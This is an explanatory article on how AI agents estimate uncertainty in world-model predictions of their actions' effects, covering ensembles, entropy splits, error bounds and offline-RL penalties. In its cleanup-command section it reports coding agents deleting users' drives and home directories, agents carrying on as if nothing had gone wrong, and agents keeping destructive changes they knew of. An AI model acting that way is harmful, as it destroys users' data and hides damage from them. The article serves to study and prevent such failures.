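# Uncertainty estimates for an AI agent's predictions of what its actions will do

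## Predicted outcomes, prediction errors and error bounds

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as moving a robot's gripper, clicking through a website, or running commands on someone's computer. Many agents use a *world model* to predict what an action will do in a given situation before they take it. The world model can be a learned model or a language model used for this purpose. Its prediction about one particular action, made before the agent takes it, is an *outcome prediction*. Outcome predictions are sometimes wrong, so researchers have developed several methods that attach a number or a range to each one, meant to show how far to trust it.

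World models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Researchers in that field trained models on observed transitions to predict future states and rewards. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) briefly surveys more recent work that applies the idea to language agents, whose situations and actions are text.

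### How an agent looks ahead

The basic loop is short. The agent has a few candidate actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and the agent picks one on the strength of those predictions. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, write the prediction step as

$$\hat{x}_{t+1}^{(i)} = \text{Predict}(x_t, a_t^{(i)})$$

where $x_t$ is the model's internal description of the situation at time $t$ and $a_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th candidate action. To look further ahead, the model takes the state it has just predicted as its new starting point and predicts again. A chain of predictions built this way is a *rollout*.

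In robotics the internal description is often a *latent state*. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant to whether the gripper will close on the cup. The model therefore compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers and learns how those numbers change when the motors move. In the classification by Kumar and colleagues, some models give the part that chooses the action only the predicted reward for a sequence of actions. Others give it the predicted latent state, or an image decoded from that state.

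A language model in the same role usually writes out the next observation as text. The general form in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

where $c$ is a description of the environment, $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions so far (including the action under consideration), and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. What counts as an observation depends on where the agent works:

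- On a website it is the next page. *DynaWeb* (2026) represents pages as accessibility trees, the structured outlines that browsers build for screen readers. The model first describes in plain words what a click will change, then applies that description to the current page.
- On a file system it is the output of the terminal, the text window in which commands run. Here the model has to keep track of what earlier commands did. The instructions to the terminal model in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) require, for instance, that an attempt to print a file fail if a previous command deleted it.
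- In a database it can be a list of changes. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, ask for each change as a table, a column, an old value and a new value.

The model always predicts from incomplete information about the situation. A file system with a million files, for example, does not fit into a prompt, so a person or a retrieval program selects what to include and may omit evidence needed to predict what the action will do. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of predicting from a fixed context.

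As of June 2026, the predictions were mediocre. The Qwen Team tested sixteen models on 2,170 real interactions from seven kinds of environment, using a judge model to compare each prediction with what happened. The team's own largest world model scored highest, with 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.25. These scores are averages over five rubric dimensions, not percentages of correct predictions. Scores were lowest on factuality, the most important dimension for an agent about to act, which measures whether the predicted file contents, search results and return values are correct.

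### The cleanup command

Suppose someone asks an agent to free disk space. Before running a command that deletes everything in a folder called `scratch`, the agent predicts that the command will delete about 2 GB of temporary files and nothing else.

Agents have wrongly predicted the effects of their actions on real machines. In November 2025 a user reported that Google's coding tool Antigravity had wiped his entire D: drive while clearing a project's cache, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). That December the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted the diagnosis of another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Code had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, a command to delete three ordinary project folders and the user's whole home directory, abbreviated as `~/`.

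Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 39% involved deletion, and where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. (People chose to publish these reports, so the percentages describe the complaints and give no rate per command.)

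Prediction error is fairly easy to measure after an action. In *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts the properties of a candidate molecule, sends the candidate to an evaluator, and computes $\delta_t = D(\hat{o}_t, o_t)$, where $D$ is some measure of distance between the predicted and the observed outcome. In molecule design, a prediction with a large $\delta_t$ uses up one evaluation, and the agent can learn from it. But when a command might delete a home directory, the agent needs to estimate the error before running it, because $\delta_t$ can only be computed after the directory is gone.

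### Scores, probabilities and bounds

An uncertainty estimate can take three forms, which are easy to confuse because each may be a number between 0 and 1.

An *uncertainty score* is a number meant to be higher when a prediction is more likely to be wrong. Predictions with a score of 0.2 should be wrong less often than predictions with a score of 0.7. The score only ranks predictions and does not guarantee anything by itself, so a score of 0.2 for the cleanup prediction does not mean it has a 20% chance of being wrong.

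A calibrated probability is a stronger claim. If the agent attaches a calibrated probability of 95% to some of its predictions, about 95% of those predictions come true. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability the agent attached. This is still a claim about a group of predictions, so it doesn't identify which 5% are wrong or whether the prediction about the cleanup command is among them.

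An *error bound* is a range or set of outcomes with a stated probability of containing the true one: $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$, where $X$ is the situation and the action, $Y$ the true outcome, $C(X)$ the set, and $\alpha$ the tolerated rate of misses. Conformal prediction is a standard way to construct such sets from past errors on calibration cases. For the cleanup command, the bound could be "between 1.7 and 2.3 GB, with probability 90%", or a list of folders that the deletion might touch. The list is more useful to a careful agent than a bare probability, because the agent can check whether losing anything on it would be a disaster.

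The test of an error bound is its *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the bound. Suppose an agent runs 200 cleanup commands, each with a 90% bound, and 180 of the true outcomes fall inside their bounds. Coverage is 90%, which matches the stated level. But if the bounds covered 178 of 190 routine commands (94%) and only 2 of 10 commands on unusual folders (20%), they are nearly useless on the folders where someone would want them. A bound also has to be narrow enough to be useful, since one that includes every file on the disk has perfect coverage but doesn't help anyone predict which files a command will affect.

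The usual measure for uncertainty scores is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random wrong prediction gets a higher score than a random correct one. Scores assigned at random give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong prediction above every correct one give 1. For example, if two wrong predictions have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three correct ones have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, there are six pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The score of 0.8 is higher than all three correct predictions' scores and 0.3 is higher than two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

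Halving all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83 because it depends only on the ranking, so a good AUROC is not evidence that the scores work as probabilities. AUROC also gives every wrong prediction the same weight. The wrong prediction with a score of 0.3 is *confidently wrong*, and an agent that stops to ask whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would act on it without asking. The AUROC would be 0.83 whether the user then lost a log file or the home directory.

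### Four ways for foresight to fail

The prediction "only temporary files" can be wrong for different reasons, and a method that detects one may miss another.

1. Chance in the environment. Another program happens to save a document into `scratch` in the second before the deletion.
2. Too little training data. The agent uses an obscure cleanup tool, and the world model's training data contained almost no examples of what its options do.
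3. Systematic error. A background service copies every deletion in `scratch` to a shared drive, and the world model leaves such services out of its predictions every time.
4. Changed rules behind a familiar appearance. `scratch` held only temporary files for a year. Last week a colleague set the analysis program to store its results there, and neither the folder's name nor the command looks any different.

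More data would not reduce uncertainty that comes from chance, called *aleatoric* uncertainty, as opposed to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Much aleatoric uncertainty is harmless. For example, the Qwen Team's judge accepts a predicted process number of 42731 where the real one was 18204, since no simulator could have known it. But the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart from outside. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car about to change lanes with an unchecked blind spot. A world model can sample several futures, but these differ both because what happens next is partly random and because the model doesn't know what is in the blind spot now. A glance over the shoulder would resolve only the second. The samples may also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1% is absent from 20 independent samples about 82% of the time.

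Training data tends to be scarcest where prediction errors have serious consequences. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a world model that reads a machine-learning program and predicts the result of running it. Its developers kept failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where accurate predictions matter most to the search for a good program. Predictions about destructive commands probably have a similar problem, since logs of competent work contain few of them.

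The best evidence on systematic error comes from office software. Gupta and colleagues built their test on ServiceNow, a platform companies use for internal requests and records, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that run in the background. In one example, an agent assigns a laptop or similar asset to an employee. This puts the employee over a limit, so one workflow lowers the employee's security clearance, and a second workflow then takes assets away because the clearance is lower. The agent receives a message that the assignment succeeded.

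The models in that test (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models, all from late 2025) consistently predicted too few changes, and even the strongest almost never got the full list right. The agents did better when they could see a log of every database change afterwards, but even the best completed only 30% of the tasks without breaking a constraint. With only the tools' own replies, they completed between 2% and 8%.

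A model that omits background workflows will very likely omit them again on later attempts. Ten samples of the cleanup prediction may then all list only temporary files for deletion, and this agreement looks like confidence. The right kind of observation can improve predictions more than repeated sampling. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) let agents experiment on a small ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules and write down the rules they inferred. The agents' predicted changes then overlapped with the true ones by 82% on average (the number of changes in both lists, divided by the number in either). Gupta and colleagues' models stayed under 30% without such experiments, but their system had far more rules, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

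The same experiment provides the clearest case of changed rules. Mishra and colleagues kept the tables and records fixed and changed one rule at a time, without announcing it. All three language models tested updated their notes when a rule was modified and when a new one was added. But when the researchers switched off the rule that computes a line item's total from its quantity and unit cost, all three kept it in their notes at full confidence. They did so even though each agent had edited the fields that used to trigger the rule (once, five times and eight times), had found the total empty every time, and had read a list of active rules that didn't include it. Agents that rebuilt their notes from scratch predicted better in this last version of the system.

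Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the evidence. The agent's procedure requires it to explain the values it observes, including the unpredicted value that a modified rule produces. A removed rule produces no value to explain, and the procedure had no step that compared what the agent expected with what it found. Adding such a step might well fix this agent, though the study covers only one platform and single changes. The step would still work only after an action had gone wrong at least once, which is too late for `scratch`, where the first time is what matters.

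### Harmful mispredictions

Most wrong predictions do not matter, such as predicting that the cleanup will free 2 GB when it frees 1.9 GB. A *harmful misprediction* is a wrong outcome prediction that leads the agent to take a harmful action it would have avoided had the prediction been right.

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes what looks like purely a prediction error. Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, tried and failed to create a folder. It reportedly went on as if the folder existed and moved the user's files into it one by one. Each move overwrote the previous file, until only one was left. The assistant would presumably have stopped if it had predicted the overwriting.

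An agent can predict the cleanup perfectly and still cause harm. Suppose it lists every file in `scratch`, including `thesis_draft_old.docx`, but takes the draft for rubbish and deletes it. The prediction was correct, but the agent misjudged whether the outcome was acceptable, and the user has lost the draft. Some systems separate prediction from judgement. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the world model first predicts the next observation for each candidate action during training, and the system then values the resulting state, so a researcher can check which step went wrong. An agent that goes straight from situation to command produces no separate prediction to check.

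Zhong and colleagues' work suggests that agents fail to recognize harmful effects often enough to worry about. They built a file system that lists the real effects of each command and lets the agent undo them, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents caught and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, the agents had the list of actual changes, which is better than any prediction, but kept the changes because they seemed to serve the task. The 290 reports also suggest that the problem is common. In 76 of them, an agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files when the user had asked for an archive, and 27 involve incorrect use of a tool, the category that includes the unescaped tilde. The reports do not record what the agents predicted, so we can't tell how many were harmful mispredictions in the strict sense.

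Uncertainty estimates for outcome predictions can help only when the agent mispredicts what its action will do. If the agent correctly predicts that a draft will disappear and sees nothing wrong with that, even a perfect uncertainty score will be low, so it won't flag the action.

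## Telling ignorance apart from chance

Suppose an agent is about to empty the folder `scratch`, and its world model predicts a 50% chance that this will delete a file the user needs. If the agent is uncertain because it has never looked inside the folder, listing the files will quickly settle the question. If it is uncertain because a colleague's program writes results there at unpredictable times, listing the files barely helps, and the agent is better off choosing an action it can undo, such as moving the folder to the trash. An agent that can't tell these cases apart will waste effort investigating when that barely helps, and will sometimes take a risk that a quick check would have resolved.

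*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) sorts a language model's uncertainty by the response it calls for. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to give one. If several answers are right, it can give one of them. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user. Ambiguity fits the older terms poorly. Researchers usually call it aleatoric uncertainty because a better model wouldn't remove it, but asking the user a single question does.

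### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The standard way to separate ignorance from chance starts from an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same prediction. Member $k$ of $K$ gives each outcome $y$ a probability $p_k(y)$, and the ensemble's forecast is the average, $\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y)$. *Entropy* measures how spread out a forecast is, in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

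It is 0 for a forecast that is certain of one outcome and 1 bit for a 50/50 forecast. Writing the average out inside the entropy of $\bar p$ gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Big[-\sum_y p_k(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)\Big]$$

Each bracket equals the member's own entropy plus $\mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p) = \sum_y p_k(y)\log_2\frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the member's forecast lies from the average. So

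$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

The last term is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of member. It is how many bits the uncertainty would fall, on average, if the agent learned which member was right. It is zero when all members agree.

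With two possible outcomes, "a needed file is lost" and "nothing needed is lost", three quite different ensembles can produce the same 50% forecast:

| Members' probability of a loss | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

For quantities such as gigabytes freed, the law of total variance does the same job. Let member $k$ predict a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$, and let $\mu$ be the average of the means. If member $k$ is right, the expected squared distance of the outcome from $\mu$ is $\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2$. Averaging over members gives

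$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

with the aleatoric estimate first and the epistemic estimate second. If one member predicts 2 GB and another 3 GB, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 GB, the terms are 0.01 and 0.25, so nearly all the variance is disagreement. (For continuous latent states, some researchers use a relative of the mutual information called the Jensen-Rényi divergence.)

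The algebra always holds, but the labels under the braces need justification. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual one. If every member has learned the true probabilities, the members agree, and any remaining spread is due to chance. If they haven't learned them, they will be wrong in different ways and so disagree. Most of the method's problems come from this second assumption.

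The labels also depend on what inputs the ensemble members receive. Suppose an ensemble is trained on thousands of folders like `scratch`, half of which held something valuable. No member receives the file listing, so all of them predict 50%, and the formula classifies the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though running `ls` would remove it. The car with the unchecked blind spot is a similar case. "Irreducible" here means only that more training on the same inputs would not reduce the uncertainty, though looking still might.

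### Ambiguous requests and several true answers

Training several large language models is too expensive for most purposes, so Hou and colleagues first tried using one model (GPT-3.5) with five different sets of worked examples in its prompt. It didn't work. On AmbigQA, a collection of search queries, some of them ambiguous, the aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both the ambiguous questions and the clear ones.

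They then turned the decomposition round. A language model writes several clarifications $C$ of the input $X$ (for "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the US), and GPT-3.5 answers each clarified version:

$$H(Y\mid X) = I(Y;C\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid X,C)\big]$$

This is the same identity with the labels swapped. Disagreement now comes from the question's possible meanings, so the mutual information $I$ estimates ambiguity, and the entropy remaining within each clarified question counts as the model's ignorance. On 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the mutual information separated ambiguous from clear questions (not wrong from correct predictions) with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers without splitting it by source, scored 0.55. With the dataset's own clarifications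 the method reached 0.90, so much of the shortfall came from guessing what a question could mean.

An agent could offer the clarifications to the user as a menu. But the estimate still depends on the model's answers, and *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets the model's ignorance affect it. For example, a request to "clear the cache" could refer to the browser or to the package manager. A model that has never learned what the package manager's command deletes may predict the same result for both readings, so the disagreement disappears even though the request is still ambiguous. Ignorance can also add disagreement, when the model makes different guesses for two wordings of the same reading.

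To fix this, they skip the answers, group the clarifications by meaning and take the entropy of the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method had an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for estimates that go through answers, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The token savings are the better argument for the method, since a detector with an AUROC of 0.63 is poor.

Clarifying a question doesn't help when it is already clear but has several true answers. For this case, Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed repeating the question with earlier answers in the prompt and checking how far the new answers shift, on the theory that earlier answers won't sway a model that has learned the true ones. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested this method on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in *The Illusion of Certainty*, an extended version of the conference paper *Entropy Is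 Not Enough*. They scored it by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error. Concordance is interpreted like AUROC but handles errors of different sizes.

On TriviaQA, whose questions have one accepted answer, repeated prompting scored between 0.69 and 0.90. On 468 questions with several true answers ("What is one essential component of the fire triangle?") it scored between 0.53 and 0.60. Semantic entropy fell from 0.73–0.91 to 0.52–0.59. The mutual information of an ensemble of three different language models fell from 0.85–0.87 to 0.50–0.51, which is chance. (By the labels in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous too, so a cleaner baseline would probably make the drop look larger.)

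Tomov and colleagues also explain the drop. They define the model's error as $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, the divergence of its forecast $p$ from the true distribution $p^*$. When only one outcome $y^*$ is possible, this reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. A spread-out forecast can't put much probability on the true outcome, so high entropy means a large error. When several outcomes are possible, a spread-out forecast may be exactly right. For example, a 50/50 forecast has no error if the outcome is a coin toss and an error of 1 bit if the outcome is certain. Because the forecast is the same in both cases, the error can't be calculated from the forecast alone. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. Their proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model, so it applies to better models too.

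They extend the point to ensembles with an example in which half the members are certain of one outcome, half are certain of the other, and the real process is a coin toss. The mutual information is at its maximum, yet the averaged forecast is perfect. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because every member is badly wrong, the agent has no way to know that their errors cancel, and it would be right to look before acting. The measured scores of 0.50 and 0.51 are a more serious problem.

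The benchmark's "true" probabilities are debatable, though. They come from how often each answer appears in Wikipedia alongside the question's keywords (31 times for heat, 32 for fuel, 25 for oxygen). Counts from other text collections gave similar proportions, but heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct every time, so a model that always answers "oxygen" makes no mistake that a user would notice.

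Goloburda and colleagues, who count any valid answer as right, found a milder decline. They tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1, with a score that is 1 when a method discards wrong answers in the ideal order and 0 when it discards at random. Averaged over the models, all 16 methods scored lower when several answers were valid. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

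Goloburda and colleagues' scoring is the closer match when any of several outcomes would be acceptable. The worse results are the relevant ones when an agent needs the odds of a rare disaster, because the whole distribution then has to be right.

### Learning from pairs of outcomes

A single forecast of 50% heads gives no hint whether the coin is fair or whether the model can't tell a two-headed coin from a two-tailed one. A second toss of the same coin does. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this. They train a model on pairs of independent outcomes for the same input, so that it learns to predict the second outcome with the first one in view. (They call this cheating.) The epistemic estimate for outcome $y$ in situation $x$ is then

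$$V(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)\,\big[\,p(y\mid y,x) - p(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $p(y\mid y,x)$ is the predicted probability of $y$ when the first outcome was also $y$. For a fair coin, seeing one head changes nothing, and $V = 0.5\,(0.5-0.5) = 0$. For a coin with two identical sides the first toss gives the second away, and $V = 0.5\,(1-0.5) = 0.25$.

To see why the formula works, let $q$ be the true probability of $y$, which varies among situations that the model can't tell apart. A calibrated model assigns probability $\mathbb{E}[q]$ to $y$ occurring once and $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ to $y$ occurring twice in a row, so $V = \mathbb{E}[q^2]-\mathbb{E}[q]^2$, the variance of the true probability around the forecast. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because a pair of outcomes contains information that a single forecast lacks.

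Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label, so human disagreement represented chance. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers scrambled the middle of each image and added more classes, the ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148 while its estimate stayed at 0.014. The best model trained on pairs estimated its error at 0.054 on the original task, where the actual error was 0.052, and at 0.153 on the harder task, where the actual error was 0.150.

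They also tried it on a small agent, an 85-million-parameter model that imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the one unsafe patch of ice was, but the model could see it only half the time. Whenever the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have sent the agent across the ice at random. The researchers accepted a path only if the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid y,x)$ was within 0.05 of 1, meaning that seeing another expert's path would hardly have changed the prediction. Only the paths around the lake passed this test when the patch was hidden.

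The two demonstrations in each pair shared the same unsafe patch. If they had come from different episodes, the patch's location would have varied within the pair, and the method would have treated it as chance. Whoever collects the pairs therefore decides what counts as ignorance by choosing what to hold fixed. For a file system, one could restore a snapshot and run the same command twice with the same background services running. The method would then treat uncertainty caused by services missing from the world model's input as ignorance, which is what an agent needs.

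Ordinary logs contain one outcome per situation. For regression, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on single outcomes can estimate the total uncertainty but can't divide it into ignorance and chance. The guarantees also require calibrated predictions of pairs. In a third experiment, with sentences about the digits of pi, the ratio should never have exceeded 1, but it occasionally passed 10,000 on malformed sentences.

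### Bias that passes for chance

In the earlier image test, an ensemble's error nearly tripled, but its uncertainty estimate did not reflect the increase. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this defect is general and that "epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete". Their main reason is bias, the systematic error that remains after averaging over all the models one might have trained.

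Say that a cleanup command always frees exactly 2 GB, and that every member predicts 1.5 GB. Networks usually learn their variance $\sigma_k^2$ from the size of their errors, so each member also reports a variance of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The members agree with one another, which makes the epistemic estimate 0 and the aleatoric estimate 0.25. In truth nothing about the outcome is random and all the error is ignorance. In general, for a true mean $f(x)$, a prediction $\hat f(x)$ and real noise $\sigma^2(x)$,

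$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\mid x\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

and a network that fits its variance to the left-hand side counts the last term as noise. An agent that trusted the split would conclude that there was nothing to find out.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on an artificial curve that swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left and varies smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, flattened the swings in the ensemble's predictions. The ensemble was therefore wrong on the left, but it reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there.

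When an ensemble's members are trained on the same data and differ only in their random seeds, their disagreement omits not just bias but also how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure the full variation, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with ten seeds each. The ensemble's estimate was lower than the variation they measured, as were the estimates from the other methods they tried.

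Training a network to output an estimate of its own ignorance directly doesn't solve the problem either. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the loss functions proposed for this purpose don't reward accurate estimates. In Johnson and colleagues' image test, a network of this type estimated its squared error at 0.053, but the actual squared error was 0.430.

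### When a partial split is good enough

Jiménez and colleagues advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on what the agent could still learn, checking for bias separately, and using several methods together.

An estimate that tends to be too low can still be useful if the agent uses it only as a reason to look. Strong disagreement is a good reason to look whenever looking is cheap. When listing a folder costs a cent and the file at risk is worth $1,000, the listing pays for itself if more than one alert in 100,000 leads the agent to save the file, so the exact number of bits doesn't matter. Weak disagreement is no reason to skip the look, because shared bias produces it too.

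The split also matters less where chance plays little part. The same deletion command run twice from the same state of the disk nearly always does the same thing, so almost all the uncertainty is ignorance, and total entropy is a good enough measure of it. Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy means a large error in this setting. Their matching result for low entropy is weaker, because it shows only that a confident prediction is *probably* right if the model is accurate on average. Outcome predictions as of mid-2026 are mediocre, so that result gives little assurance. Chance matters more with web pages that change by the minute and with other people's reactions.

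An agent that can restore a snapshot can also test the aleatoric estimate. Suppose the world model predicts a wide spread of outcomes for a command and attributes the spread to chance. If the agent runs the command ten times in a disposable copy of the system and gets the same result each time, most of the spread was due to ignorance, at least under the conditions that the copy reproduces. The copy won't include some sources of chance, such as a colleague who may save a file at any moment.

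## Disagreement among several learned world models

The usual way to build an ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). They wanted something simpler than the Bayesian neural networks of the time, so they trained the same kind of network several times and compared the results.

### Building the ensemble

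For a world model that predicts numbers, such as the position of a gripper after a motor command, the method has four steps.

1. Create several networks of the same design (five is the usual number) and give each one different random starting weights.
2. Train each network on recorded actions and their results. For every quantity, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimizes
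$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$
where $y$ is the recorded result. Too small a variance makes the second term large, and too large a variance makes the first term large.
3. Before the agent acts, feed the situation and the candidate action to every network.
4. Compare the answers, for example by the variance of the means or by the largest distance between any two of them.

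Training pushes all five networks towards the same prediction for inputs near the training data. For inputs far from that data, each network's prediction depends largely on its starting weights, so the predictions usually differ, though this isn't guaranteed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to planning. Its system, PETS, uses five networks to predict where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. On a simulated running task, it needed one-eighth as much data as a strong method without a world model.

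Chua and colleagues also pointed out that the variance a single network outputs is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data, because training never corrected it there. A network can therefore output a tiny variance in a situation it has no data on, so the agent also needs to compare the predictions of several networks.

### Why planning makes model errors worse

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the world model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The estimates are right on average. But the agent doesn't carry out an average plan. It carries out the plan with the highest estimate, and the expected size of that estimate is

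$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int x \cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.5$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The chosen plan looks 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 10 plans the figure is about 1.5 and with 10,000 it is about 3.9, so searching harder makes the overestimate larger.

The problem gets worse when the model predicts some plans less accurately than others. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans are familiar, with prediction errors of standard deviation 0.1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among the familiar plans is then about 0.25, and at least one unfamiliar plan beats it about 99% of the time. So the agent almost always picks one of the 10 plans that its model predicts badly, even though they are no better than the rest. Large prediction errors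 can therefore be common among the actions an agent chooses even when they would be rare among random actions.

This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out, so nothing corrects the model's mistakes. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained simulated walking and hopping robots in this way with no protection against model error. On three of the four robots, performance in the real simulator could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement inside the learned model. (Before the drop, the unprotected method did about as well as several good methods that used no world model, so the model was far from useless.)

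### Penalties and halts

Two replies to this problem appeared in May 2020, and most later systems vary one or the other.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward $r$ of an action $a$ in a situation $s$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is the uncertainty score and $\lambda$ is its weight. In the example with 100 plans, let $u$ be the true standard deviation of each plan's error. The agent still picks an unfamiliar plan about one time in five with $\lambda = 2$, and less than 2% of the time with $\lambda = 3$. But with $\lambda = 3$ it would also reject many unfamiliar plans that really were better.

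Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's total reward in the penalized model never exceeds its true total reward if $u$ is at least as large as the model's actual error in every situation. Nobody has such a $u$ for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees", and tune $\lambda$ by hand. This score measures the members' own variances rather than disagreement among them, and Chua and colleagues had found those variances to be arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs.

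Adding the penalty still improved the method's score on 11 of 12 standard datasets, though often by less than the spread between training runs. In a harder test, the recorded data showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The average score was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

Kidambi and colleagues stop the rollout instead of charging for it. Their score is real disagreement, the largest distance between the predictions of any two of four networks:

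$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can't leave and where it receives a penalty of $\kappa$ at every step. The planner therefore learns to avoid anything that leads there.

This method has a proof too, and it is worth putting numbers in. Suppose the detector could guarantee that on every pair it calls known, the predicted and true distributions of the next state differ by at most $\alpha$ (in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event). If the agent's starting situation is known, a policy's value in the halting model then exceeds its true value by at most

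$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ this comes to $198\,R_{\max}$. But total values can only range from $-100\,R_{\max}$ to $100\,R_{\max}$, so a model that is 99% right at every step gets practically no guarantee. The real threshold is again a hand-tuned number. In the experiments the model's estimates never exceeded the true performance by much, which is better evidence for the method than the theorem.

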